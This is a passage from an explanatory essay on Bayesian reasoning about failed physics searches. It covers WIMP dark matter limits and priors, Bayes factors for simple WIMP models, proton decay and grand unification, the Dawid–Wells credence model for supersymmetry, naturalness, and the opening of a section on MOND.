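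The detectors are now sensitive enough to detect neutrinos. Like WIMPs, neutrinos from the Sun and the atmosphere bounce off whole nuclei, and a xenon nucleus recoils in much the same way from either. No shielding can keep the neutrinos out. Sanford Lab's *LZ sets a world’s best in the hunt for galactic dark matter* reports that LZ has detected solar neutrinos. XENONnT's team calls the affected region the "neutrino fog", and its *First Search for Light Dark Matter in the Neutrino Fog with XENONnT* covers masses from 3 to 12 GeV.

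The fog begins at smaller cross-sections for heavier WIMPs. Ellis, Fowlie and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical Analyses of Higgs- and Z-Portal Dark Matter Models*, put the level for xenon at roughly 10⁻⁴⁹ cm², about a twentieth of LZ's present limit. More data can lower that level, but only slowly. Once a search has a steady background, a tenfold gain in sensitivity takes about a hundred times the exposure, and uncertainty about the number of neutrinos slows progress further. Detectors that measure recoil direction or combine different target materials could do better.

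*Construction and Science of SURF* (2026), a review of the laboratory that houses LZ, projects that LZ will reach a typical sensitivity of 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸ cm² around 2028. Physicists are planning a successor with up to 100 tonnes of xenon, for which neutrinos would be an appreciable background.

### From a limit to a detection chance

To calculate the chance of detection from a limit, we need a prior over the cross-section. A common choice is log-uniform, which gives each tenfold range the same probability. Ellis and colleagues use such priors for WIMP masses and interaction strengths because they have no view about the right order of magnitude.

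Suppose the prior runs from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰ cm², with a probability of 0.1 for each power of ten. LZ's limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ cm² lies 7.66 powers of ten below the top, so it excludes 0.77 of the prior. If the prior instead runs from 10⁻⁴² to 10⁻⁵⁴ cm², the limit excludes 5.66 of twelve powers of ten, or 0.47. Two physicists with these priors would therefore calculate detection chances of about three-quarters and about half from the same data.

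Neither range follows from a theory. The first roughly matches the cross-sections that experiments have been able to test. Its top is close to those that would explain a yearly variation in the event rate of DAMA/LIBRA, an Italian experiment whose result other searches contradict under most common assumptions. Its bottom is slightly below the level where neutrinos start to interfere with the searches. But WIMPs could have cross-sections too small for detectors to find, so a prior that ends at the limit of what is testable will tend to make the chance of detection too high.

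The second range is better justified at both ends. Someone whose prior credence in WIMPs already takes account of the early experiments should not count them again, so it makes sense to start lower than 10⁻⁴⁰. The other end is reasonable because a WIMP can annihilate at the right rate in several ways and still hardly scatter. Ellis and colleagues give the example of a WIMP with half the mass of the Higgs boson. Two such WIMPs have just enough energy to make a Higgs boson, which greatly speeds up their annihilation but not their scattering off nuclei. A very weak coupling is therefore enough to give the right amount of dark matter.

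The detection chance depends heavily on the bottom of the range, which no null result can determine. With the top kept at 10⁻⁴⁰ cm², lowering the bottom from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 10⁻⁶⁰ cm² halves the chance to 0.38. The choice of a logarithmic prior matters even more. A prior spread evenly over the cross-section itself, from zero to 10⁻⁴⁰ cm², puts 90% of its probability between 10⁻⁴¹ and 10⁻⁴⁰ cm². LZ's limit would then exclude all but about two parts in a hundred million of the prior probability.

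These figures need two corrections, one upward and one downward. First, they treat the limit as a sharp line, which makes the detection chance slightly too low, because a WIMP just below the line would still usually have produced an event. In the ideal case of no background and no events, averaging e⁻ᴺ over the whole prior raises the detection chance from 0.77 to 0.83 for the first range and from 0.47 to 0.52 for the second. Second, the limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ cm² applies only at 40 GeV. For heavy WIMPs, the limit weakens about tenfold with every tenfold increase in mass, which lowers the detection chance by 0.10 for the first range and 0.08 for the second. A physicist who thinks WIMPs probably weigh several thousand GeV should therefore use a smaller figure than one who expects about 100 GeV.

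### Colliders, gamma rays and axions

Physicists also try to make WIMPs at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). A WIMP would escape unseen, so they look for collisions in which a spray of particles or a single photon flies off with nothing visible to balance it. They also check how often the Higgs boson decays into something invisible. The data used by Ellis and colleagues limited such decays to about 24% of the total. None of these searches has found dark matter. They do not rely on any assumption about the dark matter near the Sun, but a WIMP could be too heavy for them to find. Bertone points out that a particle needs to survive for only about a microsecond to escape the detector, so even finding one at the LHC would not show that it had lasted since the early universe, as dark matter must have.

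Gamma-ray searches come closer to testing the WIMP idea itself, because they measure annihilation. WIMPs should still annihilate wherever they are dense, and dwarf galaxies have a lot of dark matter and few other sources of gamma rays. Ellis and colleagues used a combined limit on the annihilation rate, of the order of 10⁻²⁶ cm³ per second, from Fermi space telescope observations of 15 dwarf galaxies. For some lighter WIMPs, this limit is below the rate required in the early universe. However, Arcadi and colleagues warn that today's rate may differ from the early one, for instance if it depends on how fast the particles move. The limit also depends on how much dark matter each galaxy contains.

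The null results from these methods are correlated. In many models one coupling controls the signal in every kind of search, so a WIMP that interacts too weakly for LZ to detect is also more likely than average to go undetected at the LHC.

Most WIMP searches provide almost no evidence about axions. Some xenon experiments look for axion-like particles that an atom would absorb whole, and Pierre reported new XENONnT limits for masses between 0.04 and 0.2 keV. But the much lighter axions usually proposed as dark matter require other methods. The main one uses a strong magnetic field to turn axions into microwave photons inside a metal cavity. The cavity responds to only a narrow band of masses at a time, so experimenters have to retune it repeatedly, and they have covered only a small part of the possible range. Searches so far therefore had only a small chance of detecting axions, even if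 axions make up the dark matter.

### A Bayesian comparison of simple WIMPs

Ellis and colleagues calculated how much the searches up to 2017 counted against ten simple WIMP models. In each model the WIMP interacts with ordinary matter only by exchanging a Higgs boson or a Z boson, one of the carriers of the weak force. The models also differ in the WIMP's spin and in whether it is its own antiparticle, as Majorana particles are and Dirac particles are not. The calculation averages the likelihood over log-uniform priors, with masses from 1 to 10,000 GeV and couplings from 10⁻⁶ to about 12.6, and requires the WIMP to supply all of the dark matter.

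The first column of figures below gives each model's Bayes factor against the best model, using all the data. The other two columns use direct detection alone and compare each model with an imaginary one whose particle could never be detected this way, so the Bayes factor is one minus the chance of detection.

| Model | Against the best model | Direct searches up to 2017 | Projected direct searches |
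|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs, real scalar | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.006 |
| Higgs, complex scalar | 0.28 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Higgs, real vector | 0.23 | 0.1 | 0.0009 |
| Higgs, complex vector | 0.059 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Higgs, Majorana | 0.59 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Higgs, Dirac | 0.71 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Z, scalar | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 7 × 10⁻⁷³ |
| Z, vector | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7 × 10⁻⁵⁴ |
| Z, Majorana | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
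| Z, Dirac | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The searches have effectively refuted the scalar and vector WIMPs that exchange a Z boson, which should have collided with nuclei so often that the searches would have detected them. The results count moderately against the other eight models. If the projected searches also find nothing, that would count heavily against the scalar and vector WIMPs that exchange a Higgs boson. It would make little difference to most of the Dirac and Majorana models, whose particles can annihilate through an interaction while scattering only weakly through it.

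If the ten models start with equal credences, the average of the 2017 factors is 0.13, which implies a detection chance of about 0.87 for the whole set. The average for the projected searches implies a chance of about 0.94. LZ has since passed the spin-independent sensitivity of about 10⁻⁴⁷ cm² that Ellis and colleagues assumed for that projection. Both figures are higher than the ones from the log-uniform priors over cross-sections, because these models link scattering to annihilation and so predict fairly large cross-sections. More complicated models, including many based on supersymmetry, can break that link, so 0.94 is probably too high for WIMPs in general.

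The choice of prior could change the ranking of the models. When Ellis and colleagues spread the prior evenly over mass and coupling instead of over their logarithms, the average likelihood of the real scalar Higgs model rose about tenfold and that of the Majorana Z model fell about a hundredfold. The factors from direct detection alone changed little, because the same prior appears in both the numerator and the denominator of each ratio.

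The paper also shows why the usual test of fit can miss the effect of failed searches. All eight surviving models have the same best fit to the data, with a p-value of 0.27, because each still has some combination of mass and coupling that no experiment has excluded. The p-value would change only when the last such combination was excluded, whereas the Bayes factor falls as the allowed region shrinks, because it averages the fit over all the model's possible masses and couplings.

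### Five hypotheses after the WIMP searches

Suppose a physicist starts with a credence of 0.50 in WIMPs, 0.15 in axions, 0.15 in other kinds of dark matter, 0.10 in modified gravity and 0.10 in the catch-all hypothesis. Each dark matter hypothesis says that its candidate supplies nearly all of the missing mass. The total credence in dark matter is 0.80. These numbers are illustrative, but they are not extreme for someone who took WIMPs seriously before the searches began.

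If the detection chance for WIMPs is 0.8, the null results multiply the WIMP's credence of 0.50 by 0.2, leaving 0.10. The other four credences don't change, because WIMP searches would find nothing if any of those hypotheses were true. The five numbers now add up to 0.60, and dividing each by 0.60 makes them sum to 1 again. The table shows the resulting credences for detection chances of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. The wider prior over cross-sections gives a chance close to 0.5, and the ten simple models give one close to 0.95.

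| Hypothesis | Before | Detection chance 0.5 | Detection chance 0.8 | Detection chance 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIMP | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Axion | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Other dark matter | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Modified gravity | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| None of these | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| All dark matter | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

If the searches had a 0.8 chance of detecting the WIMP, their failure to find it reduces its credence by two-thirds. Credence in dark matter as a whole falls only from 0.80 to 0.67, because three-fifths of what the WIMP loses goes to axions and other dark matter candidates. Even if the searches were certain to detect the WIMP, so that finding nothing reduced its credence to zero, credence in dark matter would still be 0.60.

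The credence in modified gravity rises from 0.10 to 0.17, although no WIMP search tested the law of gravity. It rises only because the credence in WIMPs fell, and every other hypothesis on the list gains for the same reason. The odds of axions against modified gravity therefore stay at 3:2, whatever chance the searches had of detecting WIMPs. A supporter of MOND can fairly say that the null results have lowered the odds of dark matter against modified gravity, from 8:1 to 4:1 in the middle case. But they don't favor modified gravity over axions.

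How far the credence in dark matter falls depends on what share of it was in WIMPs. If that share is w and the detection chance is s, the null results multiply the odds of dark matter against everything else by 1 − ws. In the example, w is 0.625 and s is 0.8, so the odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1. Someone who also started with 0.80 in dark matter but had 95% of it in WIMPs would fall to 0.49, while someone with only 20% of it in WIMPs would fall to 0.77. Physicists who disagree about what the failed searches mean for dark matter may therefore agree about the experiments and differ only in how much of their credence in dark matter was in WIMPs.

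Adding the axion searches changes little. If they had a detection chance of 0.1, the axion's credence in the middle case would be 0.23 instead of 0.25, and the total for dark matter would be 0.66.

As with the silent beacons of Flight 447, all the direct searches could have failed for the same reason. Suppose that, if WIMPs exist, there is a 0.1 probability that they collide with nuclei in some unexpected way that none of the xenon searches could have detected. If the searches otherwise had a 0.8 chance of detecting WIMPs, their overall chance is 0.72, and the credence in WIMPs falls to 0.22 instead of 0.17.

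### Forecasts of the WIMP's decline

In 2010, Bertone predicted that physicists would either discover WIMPs within five to ten years or see their "inevitable decline". The LHC had just started running, and he thought it the most promising place to look. He also expected direct searches to become at least a hundred times more sensitive in the same period.

The experiments improved but found no WIMPs. Akerib, Araújo and colleagues (2014) report in *A Detailed Look at the First Results from the Large Underground Xenon* that LUX, LZ's predecessor, set the first limit below 10⁻⁴⁵ cm² in October 2013. By Arcadi and colleagues' 2017 review, LUX had lowered its limit to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ cm², and LZ's present limit is a hundred times stronger.

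It is less clear whether the WIMP has declined as Bertone predicted. The title of Arcadi and colleagues' 2017 review refers to the WIMP's waning, but the abstract calls WIMPs "among the best-motivated dark matter candidates". In the same year Ellis and colleagues criticized some earlier papers for judging simple WIMP models without a clear statistical method. In 2025 Aprile and colleagues still described WIMPs as one of the most promising candidates, although they have built a WIMP detector and may not be neutral.

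The table shows how a physicist's credence in WIMPs should have changed. It starts from the 0.50 in the five-hypothesis example and counts only direct searches for WIMPs of around 40 GeV. "Narrow" is the prior from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰ cm², and "wide" is the prior from 10⁻⁴² to 10⁻⁵⁴ cm².

| Limit (cm²) | Narrow: share excluded | Narrow: WIMP credence | Wide: share excluded | Wide: WIMP credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
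| 10⁻⁴⁵ (LUX, 2013) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ (LUX, by 2017) | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ (LZ, 2025) | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 10⁻⁴⁹ (neutrino level) | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.29 |

From 2013 to 2025 the limits became about 450 times stronger. A physicist with the narrow prior should have gone from a credence of 0.33 to 0.19, and one with the wide prior only from 0.43 to 0.35. With the wide prior, the credence could still be 0.29 when the searches reach the neutrino level without a detection. Bertone's forecast fits the narrow prior much better. He assumed that most of the plausible WIMPs were within reach of the LHC and of detectors with about a tonne of material, which was a reasonable reading of the models popular in 2010. He allowed that WIMPs might lie beyond the reach of those detectors, and that physicists would then have to choose between building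 larger, more expensive ones and working on something else.

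## Theories whose predictions can move out of reach

A theory can lose credence even if no search rules it out. The WIMP hypothesis can survive repeated null results because it leaves the cross-section open. Many proposals in particle physics have this freedom, which makes them look immune to null results. Hossenfelder (2018), in *Screams for Explanation*, complains that physicists have "repeatedly revised" the expected WIMP cross-section to stay below the experimental limits.

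### The Occam factor

Someone who believes a theory with an adjustable parameter has to divide their credence among the parameter's possible values. When data exclude some of those values, the credence on them is lost. Suppose a fraction f of the credence lies on values that give the evidence E a likelihood L, and that E would be impossible under all the others. Then

P(E | H) = f × L + (1 − f) × 0

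P(E | H) = f × L.

The fraction f is called the Occam factor, after William of Ockham's preference for simple explanations. More generally, it is a theory's average likelihood divided by its best likelihood, L. For a null result, L is 1 and f is one minus the chance of detection, so the rule for failed searches is a special case.

Suppose a theory predicts a particle with a mass between 0 and 10 units, all values equally probable, and a search excludes everything below 8. The theory still fits the data perfectly at a mass of 9, but its Occam factor is 0.2, so its odds against a rival that predicted no particle fall to a fifth of what they were. A starting credence of 0.5 drops to 0.17.

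A supporter can't avoid this drop in credence by replying that the theory, properly understood, always meant a mass above 8, and that the search therefore doesn't count against it. The narrower theory had a credence of only 0.1 before the search, a fifth of 0.5, and dividing 0.1 by the total credence of 0.6 that survives gives 0.17 again. Extending the range after the search doesn't help either, because the extended theory starts with whatever credence it deserved beforehand.

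In practice, physicists rarely write down those earlier credences, so after a null result they can easily believe they always thought the surviving values quite likely. This makes the Occam factor look closer to 1 than it was.

### Proton decay

Theorists did commit themselves in advance in the case of the proton. In the 1970s they proposed grand unified theories, in which the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces are remnants of a single force. The simplest is called SU(5), after its mathematical symmetry. These theories contain very heavy particles, the X and Y bosons, that can turn quarks into lighter particles such as positrons. Protons are made of quarks, so they would occasionally decay.

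Early versions of SU(5) gave the proton a lifetime as short as 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ years, according to *Deep Underground Science and Engineering Laboratory* (2011), a design report for a proposed laboratory. A thousand tonnes of water contain about 3 × 10³² protons, so with a lifetime of 10³⁰ years, about 300 of them would decay every year.

Several groups built detectors of roughly that size. According to Dawid and Wells (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, the Irvine-Michigan-Brookhaven collaboration (IMB) announced in the summer of 1983 that it had found no proton decay, and that the proton's lifetime was at least 1.9 × 10³¹ years at 90% confidence. They write that physicists had been so sure of a detection that the result came as a shock, and that confidence in grand unification stayed low for the rest of the decade.

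Dawid and Wells think the original confidence was mistaken. A proton's lifetime grows as the fourth power of the energy at which the forces unite, so a tenfold error in that energy changes the lifetime by a factor of ten thousand. Theorists had greatly underestimated the uncertainty in their calculations. In 1993 Lavoura and Wolfenstein pointed out that theories based on a larger symmetry, SO(10), could easily give lifetimes well above the IMB limit.

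By then, confidence had begun to return for a different reason. Around 1991, precise measurements at CERN's Large Electron-Positron collider (LEP) let physicists calculate how the strengths of the three forces change with energy. The strengths came very close to meeting at about 2 × 10¹⁶ GeV if supersymmetry, the hypothesis that every known particle has a partner whose spin differs by half a unit, is correct. This energy was higher than earlier estimates of around 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ GeV, and it put the predicted proton lifetime far beyond what any detector had tested.

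This recovery was partly justified. Correcting the uncertainties lowered the chance that the 1983 search would have detected proton decay, and the meeting of the three force strengths was new evidence. But the theory that had made the original prediction, minimal SU(5) without supersymmetry, did not recover. *With Neutrino Masses Revealed, Proton Decay is the Missing Link* gives a later, more cautious estimate for that theory, a lifetime of at most 10³² years for decay into a positron and a pion. The measured lower limit is 1.6 × 10³³ years. The general idea of grand unification survived because it covers many theories, which also makes it somewhat less predictive.

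*Proton Decay in Minimal Supersymmetric SU(5)* defends one of the simplest surviving grand unified theories. Whether the lack of observed proton decay rules the theory out depends on unknown properties of the superpartners, though other physicists had concluded that it does. By the paper's own account, the more complicated alternatives "unfortunately stop being predictive". According to the 2011 design report, predictions of the proton's lifetime typically vary over two or three powers of ten.

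Supersymmetry would also make protons decay very quickly if superpartners are fairly light, unless some new conservation law forbids it. Theorists usually add a law called R-parity, which makes the lightest superpartner stable. That particle would be a WIMP, and so supersymmetry came to supply a leading dark matter candidate.

Searches for proton decay continue. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0* (2026) uses 401,000 tonne-years of data from the Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan. It reports one candidate for each decay, as expected from background, and lifetime limits of 7.2 × 10³³ and 4.5 × 10³³ years. *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* (2026), which covers decays that would leave one visible particle, also reports no significant signal.

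### The Dawid–Wells model

Dawid, a philosopher, and Wells, a physicist, built a Bayesian model of how these results and the collider searches should affect the credence in low-energy supersymmetry. Low-energy here means that experiments could establish the theory's effects below some energy, such as a thousand GeV (1 TeV) or, for one variant, a million GeV (1 PeV). In their model, a credence is the probability that a theory is viable, meaning that it agrees with all the data up to a given energy. They leave aside whether the theory is true in any deeper sense.

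They start from four hypotheses, which cover every combination of low-energy supersymmetry and grand unification. The first has neither, so it includes the standard model, the established theory of the known particles and forces. They assign the following likelihoods to six pieces of evidence under each hypothesis.

| Evidence | Neither | Supersymmetry only | Grand unification only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
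| Known particles fit the families of a grand unified theory | 0.032 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| The strengths of three forces nearly meet at high energy | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 1 |
| The weak force's energy scale is 16 powers of ten below that of gravity | 0.000001 | 0.0325 | 0.000001 | 0.0325 |
| No proton decay | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Higgs boson lighter than 150 GeV | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| No superpartners at LEP or the LHC | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

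Some of these numbers come from counts. For the first row, Dawid and Wells kept the standard model's particles but varied one of their charges, and found 62 mathematically consistent sets. Only two fit a grand unified theory, which gives 2/62, or 0.032. Other numbers are judgements, including the 0.5 for the missing superpartners. In the proton row, the odds of supersymmetric grand unification relative to "neither" fall only to 0.5/0.8, or 0.63, of what they were. The odds of grand unification without supersymmetry fall to an eighth of what they were.

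Each piece of evidence could also have an explanation that nobody has thought of. Dawid and Wells therefore allow each hypothesis to include any of five additions. Four of these would each fully explain one piece of evidence. The fifth changes how the hypothesis assigns probabilities to energy scales, making each power of ten equally probable. Since each addition can be present or absent, each of the four hypotheses has 32 versions, giving 128 composite hypotheses in all.

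The model has four imaginary physicists. The optimist A and the neutral B begin with a credence of 0.10 in low-energy supersymmetry and 0.05 in grand unification, and the pessimist C begins with half as much in each. These are informed priors. A and B raise their credence in supersymmetry from a baseline of 0.025 to 0.10 because they find the theory elegant, string theory implies it, and it can supply dark matter. Since this credence already takes dark matter into account, it should not later be used as independent support for dark matter.

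A and B differ only in how readily they believe in unknown explanations. For example, A gives a probability of 0.0125 to an unknown reason why the particles fit the grand unified families, while B gives it 0.025 and C gives it 0.05. The fourth physicist, B*, agrees with B except that B* is as doubtful as C about arguments from the separation of energy scales.

The next table shows their credences in low-energy supersymmetry. Dawid and Wells give the first, second and last rows. The other two follow from their likelihoods and priors.

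| Evidence taken into account | A | B | B* | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed prior | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| First four rows of evidence | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| The same without the separation of scales | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Then no superpartners | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Then the Higgs mass | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.19 |

Most of the initial rise comes from grand unification. The first two rows of evidence are very improbable without it, and the near-meeting of the forces' strengths is best explained by grand unification combined with supersymmetry. B's credence in grand unification rises from 0.05 to 0.83 before the collider results and barely changes afterwards.

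The missing superpartners then halve the odds of supersymmetry for everyone. The Higgs mass multiplies them by about 1.6 for A, 1.8 for B and 2.2 for C, which leaves the odds somewhat below where they started for A and B, and slightly above for C. The factors differ because A's main alternative to supersymmetry is grand unification without it, which also favours a fairly light Higgs boson, while C's is the standard model alone, which does not favour a light Higgs.

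The model drops the separation of scales from the evidence once the collider data come in, which corrects a double count. Supersymmetry explains the separation well only if superpartners are light, and the LHC has mostly excluded light superpartners. The surviving variant, split supersymmetry, makes some superpartners extremely heavy and explains the separation little better than the standard model does. Counting the separation in supersymmetry's favor would therefore credit the surviving variant with an explanation that depends on light superpartners.

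### The likelihood of finding no superpartners

Dawid and Wells chose 0.5 by giving split supersymmetry and ordinary low-energy supersymmetry equal prior credence. Roughly, the LHC would have found low-energy supersymmetry and missed split supersymmetry.

This may be too generous to the theory. In their review *The LHC has ruled out Supersymmetry*, whose full title ends in a question, Constantin, Kraml and Mahmoudi (2025) recall that theoretical arguments and fits to earlier data had suggested superpartners below or around 1 TeV. Theorists published the first papers on split supersymmetry between 2003 and 2005, after LEP had closed without finding superpartners. A physicist of the 1990s would probably have given such a variant much less than half of the total.

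It may also be too harsh, because ordinary supersymmetry has not been excluded altogether. Constantin and colleagues, who answer no to the question in their title, give lower mass limits of about 2.4 TeV for the partners of gluons and of the lighter quarks, 1.3 TeV for those of the top and bottom quarks, and 1 TeV for those of the weak-force and Higgs particles. These limits assume that only two or three new particles exist and that they decay in simple ways. In a more realistic version with 19 free parameters, the signal is spread over many kinds of event, and a gluon partner of 1 TeV or a top partner of 0.4 TeV can still go undetected.

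Other values for the likelihood of finding no superpartners give these final credences, with everything else in the model unchanged:

| Likelihood under supersymmetry | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The finding that the LHC results did only moderate damage therefore depends on the 0.5. Someone who was 90% sure before the LHC ran that it would find any low-energy supersymmetry should use 0.1 instead, which lowers B from 0.69 before the collider results to 0.19 after them.

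The support that supersymmetry gets from the Higgs mass is also questionable. The model includes only whether the Higgs boson is lighter than 150 GeV, not its measured mass of 125 GeV. In the simplest supersymmetric model, the Higgs boson would weigh no more than the Z boson, about 91 GeV, without quantum corrections. Constantin and colleagues explain that reaching 125 GeV requires top partners averaging about 3 TeV or more, or unusually strong mixing between them. The measurement that favours supersymmetry over the standard model therefore also counts against light superpartners.

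*Should we still believe in constrained supersymmetry?* (2012) shows this effect in an earlier calculation. It compares a simple supersymmetric model, whose main mass parameters are below 2 TeV, with a model resembling the Standard Model. LEP's limit on the Higgs mass reduced the supersymmetric model's credibility much more than the first LHC searches for superpartners did. Only a small part of the model's parameter space could produce a heavy enough Higgs boson, and the LHC was not yet expected to have found superpartners there.

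The Higgs mass and the failure to find superpartners are not independent evidence, since heavy superpartners make both more probable. A more detailed model would divide supersymmetry into versions by superpartner mass and update on the two results together. Versions with light superpartners would lose credence from both results, while those with heavy ones would lose little.

### Naturalness and probability over parameters

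The forecast of superpartners near 1 TeV came from an argument about naturalness, the idea that a theory should not need delicately matched parameter values. *The Intrinsic and Extrinsic Hierarchy Problems* (Wells 2025) sets out the original version for the Higgs boson. Quantum effects add to the square of its mass a contribution that grows with the square of the highest energy at which the theory holds. If the standard model holds up to about 10¹⁹ GeV, where gravity becomes strong, another term in the theory must cancel this contribution to about one part in 10³⁶. In a supersymmetric theory, the contributions of particles and their partners cancel automatically, except for a remainder that grows with the partners' masses. If the partners are no heavier than about 1 TeV, the remainder is small enough that no delicate matching is needed.

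Fischer (2023), in *The Promise of Supersymmetry*, notes that naturalness supported both the claim that supersymmetry would teach physicists a great deal and the claim that they could reach it with manageable effort.

Hossenfelder objects that calling a match improbable requires a probability distribution over the parameters, which nobody has. Physicists can observe only one universe, with one set of parameter values, so they cannot infer how often other values might occur. She concludes that most of the supposedly unnatural numbers in fundamental physics are not unlikely in any measurable sense. She also thinks naturalness has a poor record. By her account, it has led to one successful prediction, the charm quark, and has failed for the Higgs mass, the cosmological constant and the strong nuclear force's equal treatment of matter and mirror-image antimatter.

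*What Naturalness Measures* (2026) fully accepts this argument but denies that it makes naturalness empty. Wells accepts part of the argument. In *Naturalness, Extra-Empirical Theory Assessments, and the Implications of Skepticism* (2018), he says a naturalness argument has little bearing on a theory's plausibility unless it states the distribution it assumes. His 2025 paper adds that the puzzle about the Higgs mass disappears if the parameters could not have had other values, though he thinks most scientists readily suppose that they could have. In *Finetuned Cancellations and Improbable Theories* (2018), he argues that if the unknown distribution doesn't vary wildly, values that need a more delicate match are generally less probable, even when nobody can say by how much.

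Dawid and Wells use Bayesian reasoning to reply to the objection. Bayes' theorem requires the overall probability of the evidence, which depends on the probabilities of all the alternative theories. Without assigning those probabilities, no one can say that any evidence significantly confirms a theory. Dawid and Wells think it inconsistent to assign probabilities to rival theories but not to the values of a parameter. They concede that treating a parameter's range as a probability has limited significance without a physical reason for the choice.

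They add that a skeptic who says the LHC has ruled out most of supersymmetry's parameter space is assigning probabilities to ranges of masses, and so is a supporter who says supersymmetry predicted a light Higgs boson. A physicist who rejects such reasoning can't count the missing superpartners as evidence against supersymmetry, because superpartners could have any mass up to the energy where gravity becomes strong. Dawid and Wells report that a minority of physicists take this view and see no reason to lower their credence in supersymmetry.

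The reply works better for the Occam factor than for naturalness. The claim that the Higgs mass is improbable supposes that the mass could have come out differently, whereas an Occam factor requires only that a physicist was unsure about a mass before a search. Similarly, the owner of a desk can divide her credence equally among its drawers without supposing that anyone chose a drawer by lottery. But two physicists can reasonably divide their credences differently, so Hossenfelder is right that the resulting number isn't a measured property of nature.

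The choice of range can matter even where the reasoning is sound. Dawid and Wells estimated how often three random force strengths would happen to meet by drawing them evenly from a range they had to choose. One reasonable range gave a chance of 0.5%, a narrower one gave 4.7%, and their table uses 0.1%. Replacing 0.1% with 4.7% in the model lowers B's final credence from 0.54 to 0.43.

In the model, naturalness raises the odds of supersymmetry only modestly. Before the collider data, the separation of scales multiplies those odds by about 2.5 for A, 1.7 for B and 1.3 for B* and C. The table gives the separation a likelihood of one in a million without supersymmetry, but a far smaller figure would change almost nothing. Even A allows about a 1% chance of some unknown explanation, and that chance accounts for most of the average likelihood. Someone who gave up naturalness would therefore still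 have a substantial credence in supersymmetry on this model.

### What "low energy" includes

The remaining premise is the definition of low-energy supersymmetry, which covers superpartner masses up to about 1 TeV for some variants and up to 1 PeV for others. Wells (2025) suggests that the lower figure is in effect the mass at which physicists who expected superpartners at the LHC would begin to feel uneasy about fine-tuning. Refuting the theory would require ruling out superpartners up to the highest mass that anybody could accept, which he puts at perhaps 1 PeV. He still thinks that the failure to find superpartners below about 1 TeV has lowered their probability.

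The standard for fine-tuning has shifted too. Constantin and colleagues describe a 1988 measure by Barbieri and Giudice, who derived upper limits on superpartner masses by requiring the measure to be at most 10. Baer and colleagues now use a related measure with a cutoff of 30, which allows the partners of gluons and top quarks to weigh several TeV with little fine-tuning. Only the Higgs boson's partners must be light, at about 200 to 400 GeV, and these are hard to find at the LHC. The newer measure may be better, but anyone who adopted it after the searches had begun to fail should ask what credence they would have given these masses beforehand.

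The Occam factor depends on how wide a mass range the theory is defined to allow. Suppose that a single mass describes all the superpartners, that each power of ten in mass is equally probable from 0.1 TeV upwards, and that the LHC has excluded everything below 2 TeV. If the range ends at 3 TeV, 12% of the credence survives. If it ends at 10 TeV, 35% survives, and if it ends at 1 PeV, 67% survives. Different physicists may be right to use different ranges, but each has to keep the same range before and after the search, so a physicist who expected superpartners below 3 TeV can't use the 67% now.

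As experiments rule out some versions of supersymmetry, experimenters turn to those that remain. Greco (2026), in *Searches for strong production of supersymmetric particles with the ATLAS detector*, says that rising mass limits make other variants, including some with extra particles, "increasingly interesting". *Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2* (2025) describes plans to collect more data and to search for superpartners that are hard to detect. Choosing experiments this way is sensible and compatible with a falling credence in supersymmetry. *Polydoxon Transformations and Scientific Reward in Physics* (2026) estimates that physicists' average credence in supersymmetry is lower than before the LHC, although many individuals are as confident as ever.

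A wide definition also weakens the link between believing a theory and expecting to find evidence for it. Constantin and colleagues accept that superpartners could be so heavy that no collider now feasible could exclude supersymmetry. Suppose that B spreads the final credence of 0.54 evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over superpartner masses between 2 TeV and 1 PeV. A new collider that could find every superpartner up to 10 TeV would cover about a quarter of that range. B should then give a discovery a probability of only about 0.14, and a null result would lower B's credence in supersymmetry to 0.47.

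## Weighing dark matter against modified gravity

Failed particle searches do little to favor modified gravity over dark matter, because they lower credence only in the particles they could have found. The comparison depends mostly on how probable the gravitational observations are under each theory.

In Bayes' theorem, a likelihood is the same whether a theorist calculates it before or after the observation. The timing still helps in judging a theory's Occam factor, the penalty for being able to fit many other results. If theorists publish a prediction before the observation, nobody can have adjusted the theory to fit the result. Otherwise, it is hard to tell how much they adjusted it.

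### What MOND predicts for a galaxy

Milgrom's 1983 proposal adds one constant to Newtonian dynamics, an acceleration a₀ of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. Let g be the acceleration that a galaxy's visible matter would cause under Newton's law. Where g is much larger than a₀, nothing changes. Where g is much smaller, the actual acceleration is √(g a₀). A star on a circular orbit has acceleration v²/r, and far from the centre g = GM/r², so

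v²/r = √(GMa₀)/r, which gives v⁴ = GMa₀.

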